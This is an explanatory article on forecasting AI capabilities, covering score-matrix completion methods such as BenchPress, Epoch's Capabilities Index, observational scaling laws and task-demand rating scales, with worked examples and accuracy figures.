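# Forecasting new AI capabilities from known tasks, and finding the ones that forecasts miss

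## What makes an AI ability new to a forecaster

Capability forecasting means estimating what a current or future AI model can do before anyone has tested it on the task in question. Most of these models are large language models, which developers train on large amounts of text and which now also write software and operate computers. Each new model comes out with scores on dozens of standard tests. Forecasters use those scores to estimate the missing ones, and to predict performance on tasks that no model has tried and by models that nobody has built. These forecasts rely on what people thought to measure, so they are obviously weak at predicting abilities that nobody thought to measure. But "new ability" can mean several different things, and a forecaster who confuses them will look for the wrong fix.

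### Basic terms

A *capability* is what a model can do under stated conditions of prompting, tools, training and number of attempts. A forecast needs a description as specific as "translates nine in ten Danish news paragraphs correctly, at the first attempt, without a dictionary", because "can translate Danish" is too vague. One success does not establish a capability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on transferring abilities between models, counts a capability as present if model M's average score E[m(M; q, p)] on a metric m, over questions q from a set Q and prompts p from a set P, stays clearly above a baseline τ, even when the wording changes slightly. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) instead classifies each question separately. A question is within the model's reach if the probability of a correct answer, on a fixed budget of computation, is at least a threshold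 δ, and out of reach if that probability is practically zero. The model occasionally solves questions between these two levels, so a lucky guess on one of them can be mistaken for an ability.

A *task* is a single problem, such as repairing one bug. A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks for repeated use, such as SWE-bench Verified, which collects problems from real software projects. Both definitions follow *Request for Proposals*, a 2025 call for research on testing AI from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. It reserves the word *evaluation* for the whole process, including the test conditions, grading and reporting. An *evaluation suite* is a set of tests that evaluators run together to describe what a model can do, for example one benchmark each for mathematics, coding and factual recall.

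A *score matrix* is a table of test scores with a row for each model and a column for each test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, compiled one from public sources with 84 models and 133 benchmarks. Only 2,604 of its 11,172 cells (23.3%) hold a score, even after they dropped the emptiest rows and columns. Their raw table, with 188 models and 316 benchmarks, was 7.6% full. The gaps are not random, since popular models have scores on popular benchmarks and newer models often appear on different tests from older ones. A forecaster can see an empty cell and try to fill it from the scores around it, but an ability that nobody has written a test for has no column in the matrix.

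*Elicitation* is the effort to get a model to show what it can do, through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. A simple example is telling a model to work step by step before it answers. The effect can be large. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the company's model GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness (the software that connects a model to a test). That harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and cut off the oldest moves as the record grew. With a setup that kept the reasoning and used a summary instead of cutting off old moves, the same model scored 38.3%.

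OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but the benchmark's own maker later found the same thing with a stronger model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra's best score was 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% on one with those memory features, this time on games that are not fully public. ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of figure, because the first compares models under identical minimal conditions and the second shows how each model performs with the tools its maker designed for it. Each score holds only under its own conditions, so the definition of a capability has to include them.

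### Four cases

Suppose a restaurant tries out a cook by having her make an omelette, a soup and a loaf of bread.

Her omelette might be far better than her references suggested. This is *a higher score than expected on a known test*. In AI, an example is FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Leading models scored under 2% at its release, and a few months later Open Philanthropy's call already cited 25% for OpenAI's model o3 (OpenAI's own figure, with much more computation per answer). A jump like that can make a forecast badly wrong, but an existing test records it, and the forecaster is wrong only about how high the score would be.

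Or the restaurant asks her to serve all three dishes to six people at once. This is *a new task that combines abilities already measured*. For a model, it might be reading a German lease and working out in a spreadsheet what the tenant owes, where translation, legal reading and arithmetic each have their own tests. The forecaster has some evidence about each ability but none about how well the model combines them. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, point out that a model with only partial competence at the component skills may pick up the rest during the task, from material in its prompt, so weak component skills don't rule out success. Combining abilities can also require an additional one. Serving three dishes at once takes timing, and if nothing in the trial depended on timing, the dinner belongs under the next heading.

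Then a delivery of fish arrives, and she can tell by the smell that it is a day too old. Nothing in the trial involved smell. Judging the fish is *a task that requires something no test requires*, and the ability behind it is an *unmeasured ability*. In a hypothetical AI case from Barnett and Thiergart, a language model whose training data included genomes might spot biological threats that people miss. A test suite covering mathematics, coding and general knowledge would not measure that ability. An unmeasured ability may still be predictable from measured ones. Good cooks may tend to have a good sense of smell, for example, but somebody has to check whether they do.

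Last, an ability can be new to a forecaster because *the model has it but was never prompted to show it*. *The Master Key Hypothesis* calls such an ability latent, meaning that prompting the model, or steering it while it runs, can bring the ability out, whereas an absent ability needs training. A good test can miss a latent ability if nothing brings it out, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games, and more benchmarks would not have helped there. If no test measures the ability, better prompting on the existing tests won't reveal it.

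### Out of which distribution?

People often describe a surprising ability as "out of distribution", a statistical term for data unlike the data used to make an estimate. The distribution could be the evaluation suite, the model's training data or the range of earlier models, so the phrase is incomplete unless the writer says which one they mean.

The same task can be new in one sense and familiar in another. A model's training data may include thousands of Welsh crosswords even though no benchmark contains one. The makers of ARC-AGI-3 designed its games to be unfamiliar to any player, yet the benchmark is part of the suite for anyone who runs it. The model itself can also be unusual. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that their method cannot reliably predict a model whose pattern of scores has no close match among the models in their table, even on an ordinary test. Emergent abilities, which are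 absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, are a problem of this last kind.

From here on, "out of distribution" without a qualifier means outside the suite. Forecasters can inspect the suite, but they usually can't inspect the training data because most leading developers do not publish it.

### Which tasks are similar?

A forecast for an unfamiliar task usually starts from similar tasks. Two tasks may be similar because they share a topic, because their instructions use much the same words, or because models that do well on one tend to do well on the other.

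Which tasks are closest to chess puzzles, where a model has to find the best move in a given position, depends on how closeness is measured. Other board games are closest in topic. A question that gives the same position and asks which famous game it comes from would be close in wording, though it tests memory and involves no calculation. Programming and office work are closest in scores. *A Fast and Loose Clustering of LLM Benchmarks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, measured the distance between two benchmarks as the average gap between models' standardised scores on them, then grouped 27 benchmarks by three methods. All three put chess puzzles with SWE-bench Verified, GDPval (OpenAI's test of economically useful work) and a benchmark of command-line jobs. The author guesses that they all depend on reasoning through several steps.

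The author is also right to have little confidence that the groups will last, because many pairs of benchmarks have only a few models in common. Better evidence comes from Zeng and Papailiopoulos, who hid parts of their score matrix and predicted the rest. Their predictions got worse when they hid every benchmark that correlated at 0.85 or more with the target, but hiding every benchmark in the target's own category made no detectable difference; chance alone would produce a shift at least that large more than 70% of the time. In their data, SWE-bench Verified correlates strongly with competition mathematics.

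Scores on two benchmarks are slightly more correlated when the benchmarks share a topic. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. Because the difference is small, it makes sense to reserve the term *neighbour task* for a measured task whose scores rise and fall with those of the target, whatever its topic.

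Correlations between task scores have two limitations. First, they depend on which models are included. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank the same way on almost any test, which raises the correlations, and that benchmarks may disagree over a narrower span of dates. The second limitation is worse for studying new abilities. A correlation needs scores on both tasks, so nobody can compute this most useful measure of similarity for a task that no model has attempted.

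### Success, failure and silence

If a model breaks into a test server, we know it can break into that server, even if later attempts fail. Barnett and Thiergart call this a lower bound on what the model can do. A failure shows only that the model did not succeed with the prompts, tools and number of attempts used in the test. One set-up in which a model does a task reliably is enough to show that it can do the task, but showing that it cannot would require ruling out every set-up, including those that nobody has invented yet.

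Their example is CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on finding and exploiting flaws in software. In the first published results, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common class of flaw. A project called Naptime then built better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work, and the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% when it could try several times. Repeating the original test would not have revealed this ability. If a model fails all of 100 independent attempts at a task, we can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 3%, but only in that set-up.

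Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a model's failure at a task is not strong evidence that it lacks the ability. That seems slightly too strong as a general rule. A failure after weeks of expert prompting and further training should change an estimate more than a failure after one plain question. They also grant that, where the concern is misuse, evaluators only need to be better than attackers at drawing out what the model can do. Still, no amount of effort can establish a firm upper limit on the model's abilities.

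Individual failures and successes both need careful interpretation. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists mundane reasons a model might fail a single item, including ambiguous wording and a fault in the program that reads the answers. Success may not carry over to other tasks. If a model answers 60% of the questions in a standard cybersecurity set, a forecaster can expect it to answer about 60% of further questions from that set, but can't predict as precisely how it would perform in an attack on a real network.

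Having no test result for an ability is weaker evidence that a model lacks it than a failed test is. If a test suite doesn't cover an ability, a model that has it and a model that lacks it can get identical scores, and the difference may go unnoticed until a user discovers it by chance.

### Why funders and governments want better prediction

Open Philanthropy issued its call because it doubted that evaluations were ready for the role policy was giving them. Much of that policy consists of "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises a specific step, such as pausing training or tightening security, once a model passes a capability threshold. These commitments are attractive because people who disagree about the speed of AI progress can support the same one. People do disagree, and the call cites a 2023 survey in which machine-learning experts' median date was 2048 for automating all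 tasks and 2120 for automating all occupations, though the two sound nearly the same. But the commitments depend on somebody noticing when a model nears a threshold, and the call describes current evaluations as "closer to snapshots of current model performance than guides to future development".

Governments have a similar stake. In July 2025 the European Commission released a voluntary Code of Practice to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter sets out how the EU expects developers of the most advanced models to test and secure them against a range of foreseeable harms. A developer has to foresee a harm before choosing a test for it, so it needs some idea of what a model might be able to do before it has any test scores.

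The tests that matter most for safety are often slow and expensive. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) lists what a better understanding of the links between capabilities would allow. Cheap tests could show when an expensive one is worth running, and evaluators could pick out surprising results that need a closer look. The most ambitious hope is to predict important capabilities directly from simpler tests. Coefficient Giving leaves open how robust such predictions are when the capability is complex or emergent, and whether they would hold for models of a different size or design.

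## Predicting a score on a test that other models have taken

A missing score in a score matrix is easiest to predict when the model has taken other tests and other models have taken this one. Statisticians call filling in such gaps *matrix completion*. Its best-known use is in recommendations. Netflix once offered a million-dollar prize for better predictions of how a viewer would rate a film, based on her ratings of other films and other viewers' ratings of that one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method, BenchPress, applies matrix completion to their matrix of 84 AI models and 133 benchmarks, with models in place of viewers and benchmarks in place of films.

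### How BenchPress fills an empty cell

BenchPress first converts each percentage score s to log-odds with the *logit* transform, log(s / (100 − s)), because the significance of a ten-point gain depends on the starting score. A model that goes from 50% to 60% has removed a fifth of its errors, while one that goes from 89% to 99% has removed ten in eleven. In log-odds, the first gain is 0.41 and the second is 2.50. BenchPress leaves scores that aren't percentages, such as competitive programming ratings, on their original scale.

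Next, BenchPress standardises each column by subtracting the column's average and dividing by its standard deviation. A value of +1 then means a score one standard deviation above the average of the models that took the test, whether the test is easy or hard.

The core of the method is a formula for x̂, the standardised score that a given model should get on a given test:

x̂ = μ + a + d + (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)

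Here μ is the average of all the known standardised scores. The model's offset, a, is how far its average lies above or below μ, and the test's offset, d, is defined the same way. The part in brackets corrects for this particular pairing of model and test, since some models do better on some kinds of test than their overall level suggests. Each model has two numbers, u₁ and u₂, and each test has two, v₁ and v₂, which is why the correction is said to have *rank 2*. For example, u₁ could be a model's leaning towards coding and v₁ how much a test rewards that leaning, although the program isn't given any meanings for the numbers.

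BenchPress chooses the u's and v's that minimise the total squared error on the known scores plus a penalty, which is 0.1 times the sum of the squares of the u's and v's. The penalty keeps the corrections small where there is little evidence for them. The program uses *alternating least squares*, which means it holds the tests' numbers fixed while it solves for the models' numbers, then does the reverse, and repeats. It averages the results from ten random starting points, then reverses the standardisation and the logit to get back to a percentage.

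A hypothetical model, Heron, has taken tests of algebra, factual recall and reading long documents, but not a coding test that other models have taken.

| Test | Heron's score | Log-odds | Column average | Column standard deviation | Standardised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 90% | 2.20 | 1.00 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Factual recall | 60% | 0.41 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Long documents | 50% | 0.00 | −0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
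| Coding | unknown | unknown | −0.40 | 1.00 | to predict |

Standardising has given every column an average of zero, so μ and d are zero, and the difficulty of the coding test is added back only at the end. Heron's offset a is the average of its three standardised scores, 0.60. Suppose the fit gives Heron the numbers 0.5 and −0.2 and the coding test the numbers 0.6 and 0.5. The correction is then 0.5 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.20, and the predicted standardised score is 0.80. Multiplying by the column's standard deviation and adding its average gives log-odds of 0.40, which is a score of 60%. An average model would get about 40% on this test. Heron's general strength raises the prediction to 55%, and the correction adds another five points.

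### How accurate the predictions are

To test the method, Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores and fitted BenchPress to everything else. They repeated this with different random splits, making about 20,000 predictions in total. The median error was 4.6 points, compared with about 10 points for always guessing the test's average.

A median error of 4.6 points is small given how messy the data are. Changing the test software can shift a model's score on the same benchmark by more than five points, and repeating a run can shift it by one to three. A better method may not reduce the error much on public scores like these. However, the typical error varies about fortyfold from one model to another, and the large errors are the ones of interest to anyone looking for surprising abilities.

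The predictions are also good enough for most comparisons between models. When two models' true scores on a test differed by at least five points, BenchPress put them in the right order 92.1% of the time. With near-ties included, the figure was 83.8%.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked the language model GPT-5.5 to estimate the same hidden scores, showing it the results of the five most similar models. Its median error was 3.50 points when it could see the names of the models and benchmarks, and 4.70 when it couldn't. Some of the advantage of seeing the names probably came from published results or the models' reputations in GPT-5.5's training data. That information would probably help a chatbot less in estimating scores on a brand-new benchmark.

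Scores for new releases are harder to predict, because a new model has no scores in the matrix yet. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested this on 27 models released between January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1) and November 2025 (GPT-5.1). For each model, they fitted BenchPress only to earlier releases, then revealed a few of the new model's scores and predicted the rest. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten.

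The last of these figures is too low because the calculation counts every revealed score as a prediction with zero error. Suppose a model has 25 scores and BenchPress is given ten of them. Ten of the 25 errors are then zero, so the median, which is the thirteenth smallest, is only the third smallest of the fifteen errors on unrevealed scores. Revealing more scores surely helps, but the typical error on a score that is still unknown must be higher than 2.57 points.

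The paper's headline result is that a model's scores on five well-chosen tests can predict the rest of its scores with a median error of 3.93 points. The five are GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions), Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from experts), Codeforces (competitive programming), MMLU-Pro (broad academic knowledge) and ARC-AGI-1 (visual puzzles). The same caution applies here, because the five tests' own scores again count as perfect predictions, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the tests using the same matrix on which they measured the error. They say the selection should be redone for a different matrix. A set limited to cheap tests did nearly as well, with an error of 4.55 points.

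The method does work on other data. On an August 2026 update of the matrix, with 129 models and 253 benchmarks, the median error in the hide-half trial was 4.43 points. On two other public collections, it was just under 3 points, compared with 4.1 and 7.0 points for guessing each benchmark's median.

Evaluators can also tell in advance which predictions are less reliable. Zeng and Papailiopoulos trained a small model to estimate the risk of error in each cell from how much several prediction methods disagree about it and how many related scores support it. The median error was 1.83 points among the fifth of cells that the model rated safest. An evaluator with a limited budget could accept those predictions and spend the money on running the tests that the model rates as risky.

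### What makes a score easy to predict

Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked sixteen possible influences on the error. For some, such as model size, they looked for a correlation with the error. For the rest they used *ablations*, in which they removed or changed part of the matrix, ran BenchPress again and compared the errors on the same tests or models. They accepted an effect only if its p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least that large by chance, was below 0.01 for both the percentage error and the error in points.

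| Feature or change | p, percentage error | p, error in points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tests** | | | |
| Scores vary widely across models | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | Harder to predict |
| Median score on the test | < 0.001 | 0.054 | Not accepted |
| Two factors describe the test's scores well | 0.150 | 0.036 | Not accepted |
| Remove three quarters of the target's remaining scores | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | Error rises |
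| Hide all tests correlated with the target at 0.85 or more | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | Error rises |
| Remove three quarters of the scores shared with the strongest neighbour | 0.209 | 0.035 | Not accepted |
| Hide all tests in the target's category | 0.832 | 0.725 | Not accepted |
| **Models** | | | |
| Size (25 models with published sizes) | 0.101 | 0.263 | Not accepted |
| Reasoning model (works through a problem before answering) | < 0.001 | 0.003 | Easier to predict |
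| High median score | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | Easier to predict |
| Two factors describe the model's scores well | 0.389 | 0.042 | Not accepted |
| Hide all models correlated with the target at 0.95 or more | < 0.001 | 0.004 | Error rises |
| Remove three quarters of the scores shared with the closest model | 0.033 | 0.309 | Not accepted |
| Hide all models from the same developer | 0.011 | 0.094 | Not accepted |
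| Hide three quarters of the model's scores instead of half | < 0.001 | < 0.001 | Error rises |
| Fit to the oldest third of models instead of the middle third, to predict the newest | 0.002 | 0.002 | Error rises |

A p-value doesn't give the size of an effect, and "not accepted" can mean that there was too little data to show one. The result for models from the same developer narrowly missed the threshold on one of the two measures. The result for categories was far from the threshold, though it covered only 43 of the benchmarks.

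Hiding every test on the same topic does little harm to the prediction, mostly because tests on other topics are good substitutes. Of the 132 benchmarks that share enough models with another to compare, 127 have a correlation of 0.85 or more, positive or negative, with at least one other benchmark, and the median correlation with the best match is 0.97. If every other coding test is hidden, a mathematics test that ranks the models in nearly the same order can be used to predict the score instead. It therefore makes sense to define neighbour tasks by their scores and not by their topic.

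But correlations depend on which models are included. GDPval, the test of office work, has a correlation of 0.99 with WideSearch, a test of gathering information from the web. Only five models have scores on both, and all five are among the strongest available, so the best model overall tends to score highest on both tests. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn against concluding that ability at office work predicts ability at web search. A high correlation is a good reason to use one score to guess another for a model like those in the matrix, but it is weak evidence that the two tasks require the same ability. If a developer trained its next model intensively on competition mathematics and neglected software, a forecaster who relied on the usual link between mathematics and coding scores could be badly wrong.

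### One general factor, or two

BenchPress needs so few scores because models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others. Psychologists noticed the same pattern in people's test results over a century ago and named the shared component *g*, for general intelligence. In *Evidence of Interrelated Cognitive-Like Capabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), David Ilić and Gilles Gignac looked for a similar component in the scores of 591 language models on 12 benchmarks. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, a single factor explained 85% of the variation in scores. An earlier analysis of 29 models on 27 tasks found three factors: reasoning, comprehension and basic language modelling.

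Epoch AI builds its Capabilities Index on the assumption that one factor is enough. The index gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score, as a fraction, is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability C equals the benchmark's difficulty D should score 50%, and the slope α sets how fast the score climbs as capability rises. A computer fits all the C's, D's and α's together so that the curves pass as close as possible to the known scores. The prediction for an unknown score is the value of the benchmark's curve at the model's C. Two models' capabilities can be compared even if they share no benchmark, provided that other models link the benchmarks they took. In log-odds the formula is α(C − D), so the index is closely related to BenchPress, but it has one number for each model where BenchPress has an offset and two corrections.

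There seems to be a second, much weaker factor. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI split benchmark scores into a general component and a remainder that depends on the developer, and the title of his 2025 post, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, names the remainder after Anthropic's Claude models. The BenchPress matrix has a similar structure. All 133 benchmarks contribute to its first factor in the same direction, and a model's position on that factor closely follows its average score. The second factor has long-document and coding tests at one end and competition mathematics and web search at the other. Four of the five models at the coding end are Claudes. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite work suggesting that this factor may partly reflect how much a model has been trained on the kind of task being tested.

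Their evidence for using only two factors is that predictions of hidden scores got worse when they allowed more. On the log-odds scale, this held even when they removed the 17 newest models from the fit and predicted each one separately, so BenchPress can't simply have been copying scores from very similar models. They also examined the largest blocks of the matrix with no gaps, and two factors explained over 90% of the variation in each block. But these blocks are small. One has 42 models but only four benchmarks, and another has 13 benchmarks but only six models. With six models, five factors would explain all the variation, whatever the scores were.

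AI models may still have more than two abilities. In a table of 133 standardised columns, each column accounts for 1/133 of the total variation, so two factors could explain 90% of it and still explain nothing about 13 of the tests. An ability that only one benchmark measures would barely change the total, and the table would miss any ability that no benchmark measures. The low rank is a finding about the tests people have chosen to run and the models they have chosen to test. Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept that a third factor may appear as the table grows.

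### Observational scaling laws

The general factor has an older use in forecasting. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto took each model's results on a fixed set of standard benchmarks, which nearly every model in their data had taken, and reduced them to a few capability measures. For each target task, they fitted a curve from those measures to the scores of the models that had attempted it, then used the curve to predict the scores of stronger models. An ordinary scaling law relates performance to the computing power used for training, and usually requires a researcher to train a series of models. Ruan and colleagues instead used public models that others had already trained.

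The observational scaling law needs a nearly full table of scores. The benchmarks in its original data had under 5% of scores missing, against 76.7% in the BenchPress matrix. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos ran it on that matrix, its median error was 5.94 points using the eight fullest columns as the fixed set, and 12.17 after filling in the whole matrix first. BenchPress's median error on the same trial was 4.63. They acknowledge that testing on BenchPress's own matrix favors BenchPress. They consider the observational scaling law the better tool when the model to be predicted is stronger than everything in the table and has no comparable model there, as is often the case in frontier forecasting.

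### Two newer methods

BenchPress assumes a particular structure and fits it to each new matrix. *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model* (Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a neural network, MatrixFormer, on more than a million artificial matrices with gaps in them. The network learned to recognise various kinds of structure and can fill the gaps in a new matrix without further training. The same network handles film ratings, medical tables and economic data as well as benchmark scores.

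MatrixFormer's advantage on benchmark scores depends on how full the matrix is. Saha and colleagues held out a tenth of the models at a time, revealed up to 15 scores for each, and compared MatrixFormer with kernel ridge, a method that predicts from the correlations between tests. They measured errors in standard deviations of each test's scores.

| Matrix | Cells filled | MatrixFormer | Kernel ridge |
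|---|---|---|---|
| Early BenchPress matrix (83 models, 49 tests) | 33.8% | 0.907 | 1.179 |
| Merged from nine collections (118 models, 114 tests) | 31.1% | 0.608 | 0.717 |
| MTEB (263 models, 56 tests) | 77.3% | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| MMLU (5,452 models, 57 subjects) | 100% | 0.290 | 0.271 |

MatrixFormer beats kernel ridge where the gaps are large, as they usually are for frontier models. But kernel ridge was a weak baseline on the early BenchPress matrix, where it did about as well as guessing each test's average. Saha and colleagues did not run BenchPress's own predictor, and their error measure gives extra weight to large misses, so we can't tell from these figures whether MatrixFormer or BenchPress's predictor is better.

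*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (Helm, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) made a bigger change by using the models' actual answers. A score of 60% doesn't show which questions a model got right or how it answered them. The method turns every question and answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how similar two models' answers are, giving more weight to answers to similar questions, so it can compare models that have no questions in common. It places models with similar answers close together on an eight-dimensional map, and predicts a missing score from the scores of the five nearest models that have taken the test.

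This helps most when there are few other models to learn from. On 18 tasks from HELM, a public leaderboard, with ten models in the table, the newer method's mean error was 0.120 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.139 for low-rank completion like BenchPress's. With all 93 models, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.104 and 0.105. On a second collection of 16 tasks and 45 models, the newer method's error was clearly lower even with every model included (0.070 against 0.096). These errors look large beside BenchPress's 4.6 points, partly because they are means and partly because Helm and colleagues made the trial harder by excluding all other models made by the target model's developer.

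Recorded answers are even more useful if the evaluator can also ask the new model a question or two from the target test. With one question per task on HELM, the mean error was 0.137, about the same as asking four questions and averaging the results. With eight questions, the simple average had a lower error than the method that uses recorded answers (0.092 against 0.109), and a blend of the two had the lowest, at 0.073. Most large public leaderboards, however, publish only scores and not the answers this method needs.

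### When the whole column is empty

Every method in this section needs some models' scores on the target test. Without them, BenchPress can't fit v₁ and v₂, and it has no average or standard deviation for converting its prediction back to a percentage. The Epoch curve has no difficulty or slope for the test, and an observational scaling law has no target scores to fit. The answer-based method could still find the five models closest to the new one, but it would have no scores from them on which to base a prediction.

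A few scores may not be enough. Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only benchmarks that at least eight of their models had taken, and their predictions got worse when they removed most of a benchmark's scores. So these methods become useful only after somebody has written the test and paid to run it on several models. A forecast for a test that nobody has run needs information from outside the matrix of scores, such as a description of the task.

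## Predicting a score on a task that no model has taken

A forecast for a task that no model has attempted has to come from the task's questions or a description of them. A forecaster can work out which abilities the task requires and check whether a given model has them. She can also show a language model the description and ask it to estimate the score from what it has learned about similar tasks.

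### Rating what a task demands

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed method for breaking tasks down into abilities. It describes every test question with 19 numbers, 18 of which are ratings of how much the question demands. *Nature* published a revised version in April 2026.

| Group | Scales |
|---|---|
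| General capabilities (11) | Attention and scanning, verbal comprehension, verbal expression, forming concepts and abstractions, identifying relevant information, critical thinking, knowing what one does and doesn't know, modelling other minds, logical reasoning, quantitative reasoning, spatial and physical reasoning |
| Knowledge (5) | Applied sciences (including medicine and law), everyday life, formal sciences, natural sciences, social sciences and humanities |
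| Other sources of difficulty (2) | Atypicality (how unlikely the question is to have appeared online, in textbooks or in other tests), volume (how long a competent person would need) |
| Correction for guessing (1) | Unguessability, from 0 to 100; a multiple-choice question with four options has a value of 75 |

The list includes atypicality because a model may have memorised the answer to a common question. It includes volume because a question that requires ten easy sums to be right is harder than a question with one, but takes no more skill at arithmetic.

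The 18 demand scales run from 0, meaning that the question doesn't require the ability, to 5+. To make levels comparable across scales, Zhou and colleagues use a rule of thumb that about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l, so one in ten at level 2 and one in a thousand at level 4.

Zhou and colleagues have not yet calibrated the levels on people, and one of their examples suggests that they should. In the Sally–Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. They suggest that this may be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. By the rule of thumb, only one person in a thousand should get it right, yet most schoolchildren do.

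Rating thousands of questions on 18 scales by hand would take far too long, so GPT-4o does it. For each scale, it receives a rubric that describes every level and gives three example questions for each level. Five of the researchers also rated a sample of 900 questions, with three people rating each question, and discussed those on which they disagreed by two levels or more. GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86 on an index where anything above 0.7 counts as good. This shows that GPT-4o applies the rubrics roughly as the researchers intended, but only accurate predictions can show that the rubrics measure something useful.

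The ratings of all the questions in a task make up its task-demand profile, which can be quite different from what the task's name suggests. MedCalcBench is a benchmark of medical calculations, but its questions depend heavily on attention and scanning, because the model has to process a lot of information about the patient before it can calculate anything. A forecaster who relied on the name would look at a model's medical knowledge and arithmetic, and might overlook its ability in attention and scanning.

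### Measuring a model on the same scales

To place a model on these scales, Zhou and colleagues have it answer 16,108 rated questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. They did this with 15 models from OpenAI, Meta and DeepSeek. For each scale, they discard questions that are rated higher on any other scale, so that a wrong answer is more likely to reflect the ability they want to measure. They plot the model's success rate on the remaining questions at each level and fit an S-shaped curve to the points. The model's ability is the level at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success.

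For Meta's Llama-3.1-405B on natural sciences, 3,785 questions remained after this filter, and the model's ability score was 4.3. It should therefore get about half the questions right at a demand of 4.3, more than half at level 3 and less than half at level 5. Eighteen such scores make up its *ability profile*.

An ability measured this way does not depend on how many hard questions the collection contains. Llama averaged 62% on those natural science questions. If the researchers had included each level 5 question 500 times, that average would have fallen below 40%, but Llama's ability would still have been 4.3. The ability doesn't depend on other models either, whereas BenchPress's numbers for a model can change whenever the matrix gains new rows.

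The ability measurements are least reliable for the strongest models, because the collection has few questions at level 5 and above, and the best models still answered a fair share of those. Any ability above 5 is therefore an extrapolation, which relies partly on an artificial point that the researchers add at level 20, where they assume a success rate of zero. The best of the 15 models, OpenAI's o1 from December 2024, got 84% of all the questions right, so measuring newer models would require harder questions.

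Because both profiles use the same scales, a forecaster can compare them directly. In a simple example from the preprint, a model has four abilities at levels 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model should fail because its second ability is two levels short, and the surplus in its third doesn't make up for that.

Comparing a model's abilities with a task's demands also helps to explain real scores. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B, a small reasoning model, has abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning, 4.3 in logical reasoning and 4.2 in forming abstractions. A typical question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, requires levels of only 2, 1 and 0 in these three abilities, and the model scores 90.5%. Questions in the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems, require levels around 4 and sometimes 5, and the model scores 13.3%. On GPQA, a graduate-level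 science test, it scores 59.1%, slightly below its 61.8% on the easy version of OlymMATH. The reasoning in GPQA is easier, but the questions require much more scientific knowledge.

For numerical predictions, Zhou and colleagues train a separate program for each model, called an *assessor*. Each assessor is a *random forest*, which combines many decision trees that sort questions by a series of tests, such as whether the logical reasoning demand is above 3. The assessor learns from the model's past answers which combinations of the 19 numbers tend to go with success. GPT-4o rates the demands of a new question, and the assessor uses those ratings to estimate the probability that the model will answer correctly, without anyone running the model. The predicted score on a new test is the average of these probabilities over all its questions.

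### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

Zhou and colleagues judge the assessors by two measures. The first, AUROC, is the chance that the assessor gave a higher probability to a randomly chosen question that the model got right than to a randomly chosen question that it got wrong. A score of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The second, calibration error, is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual success rate. With a calibration error of 0.04, a model might get 66% or 74% of the questions right when the assessor predicted 70%.

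| Questions to predict | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from tasks in the training data | 0.84 | 0.01 |
| Questions from tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 0.02 |
| Questions from benchmarks left out of the training data | 0.75 | 0.04 |

These are averages over the 15 models, weighted toward those that answered more questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues also trained a language model, Llama-3.1-8B, to predict success from the text of each question. It matched the assessors' AUROC on familiar tasks, but fell to 0.79 on left-out tasks and much further on left-out benchmarks. Training it took around 300 hours on a graphics processor, compared with about four seconds on a laptop chip for an assessor. Apparently, a question's wording is enough to predict success well when the predictor has seen similar questions, but the demand ratings help more when it hasn't.

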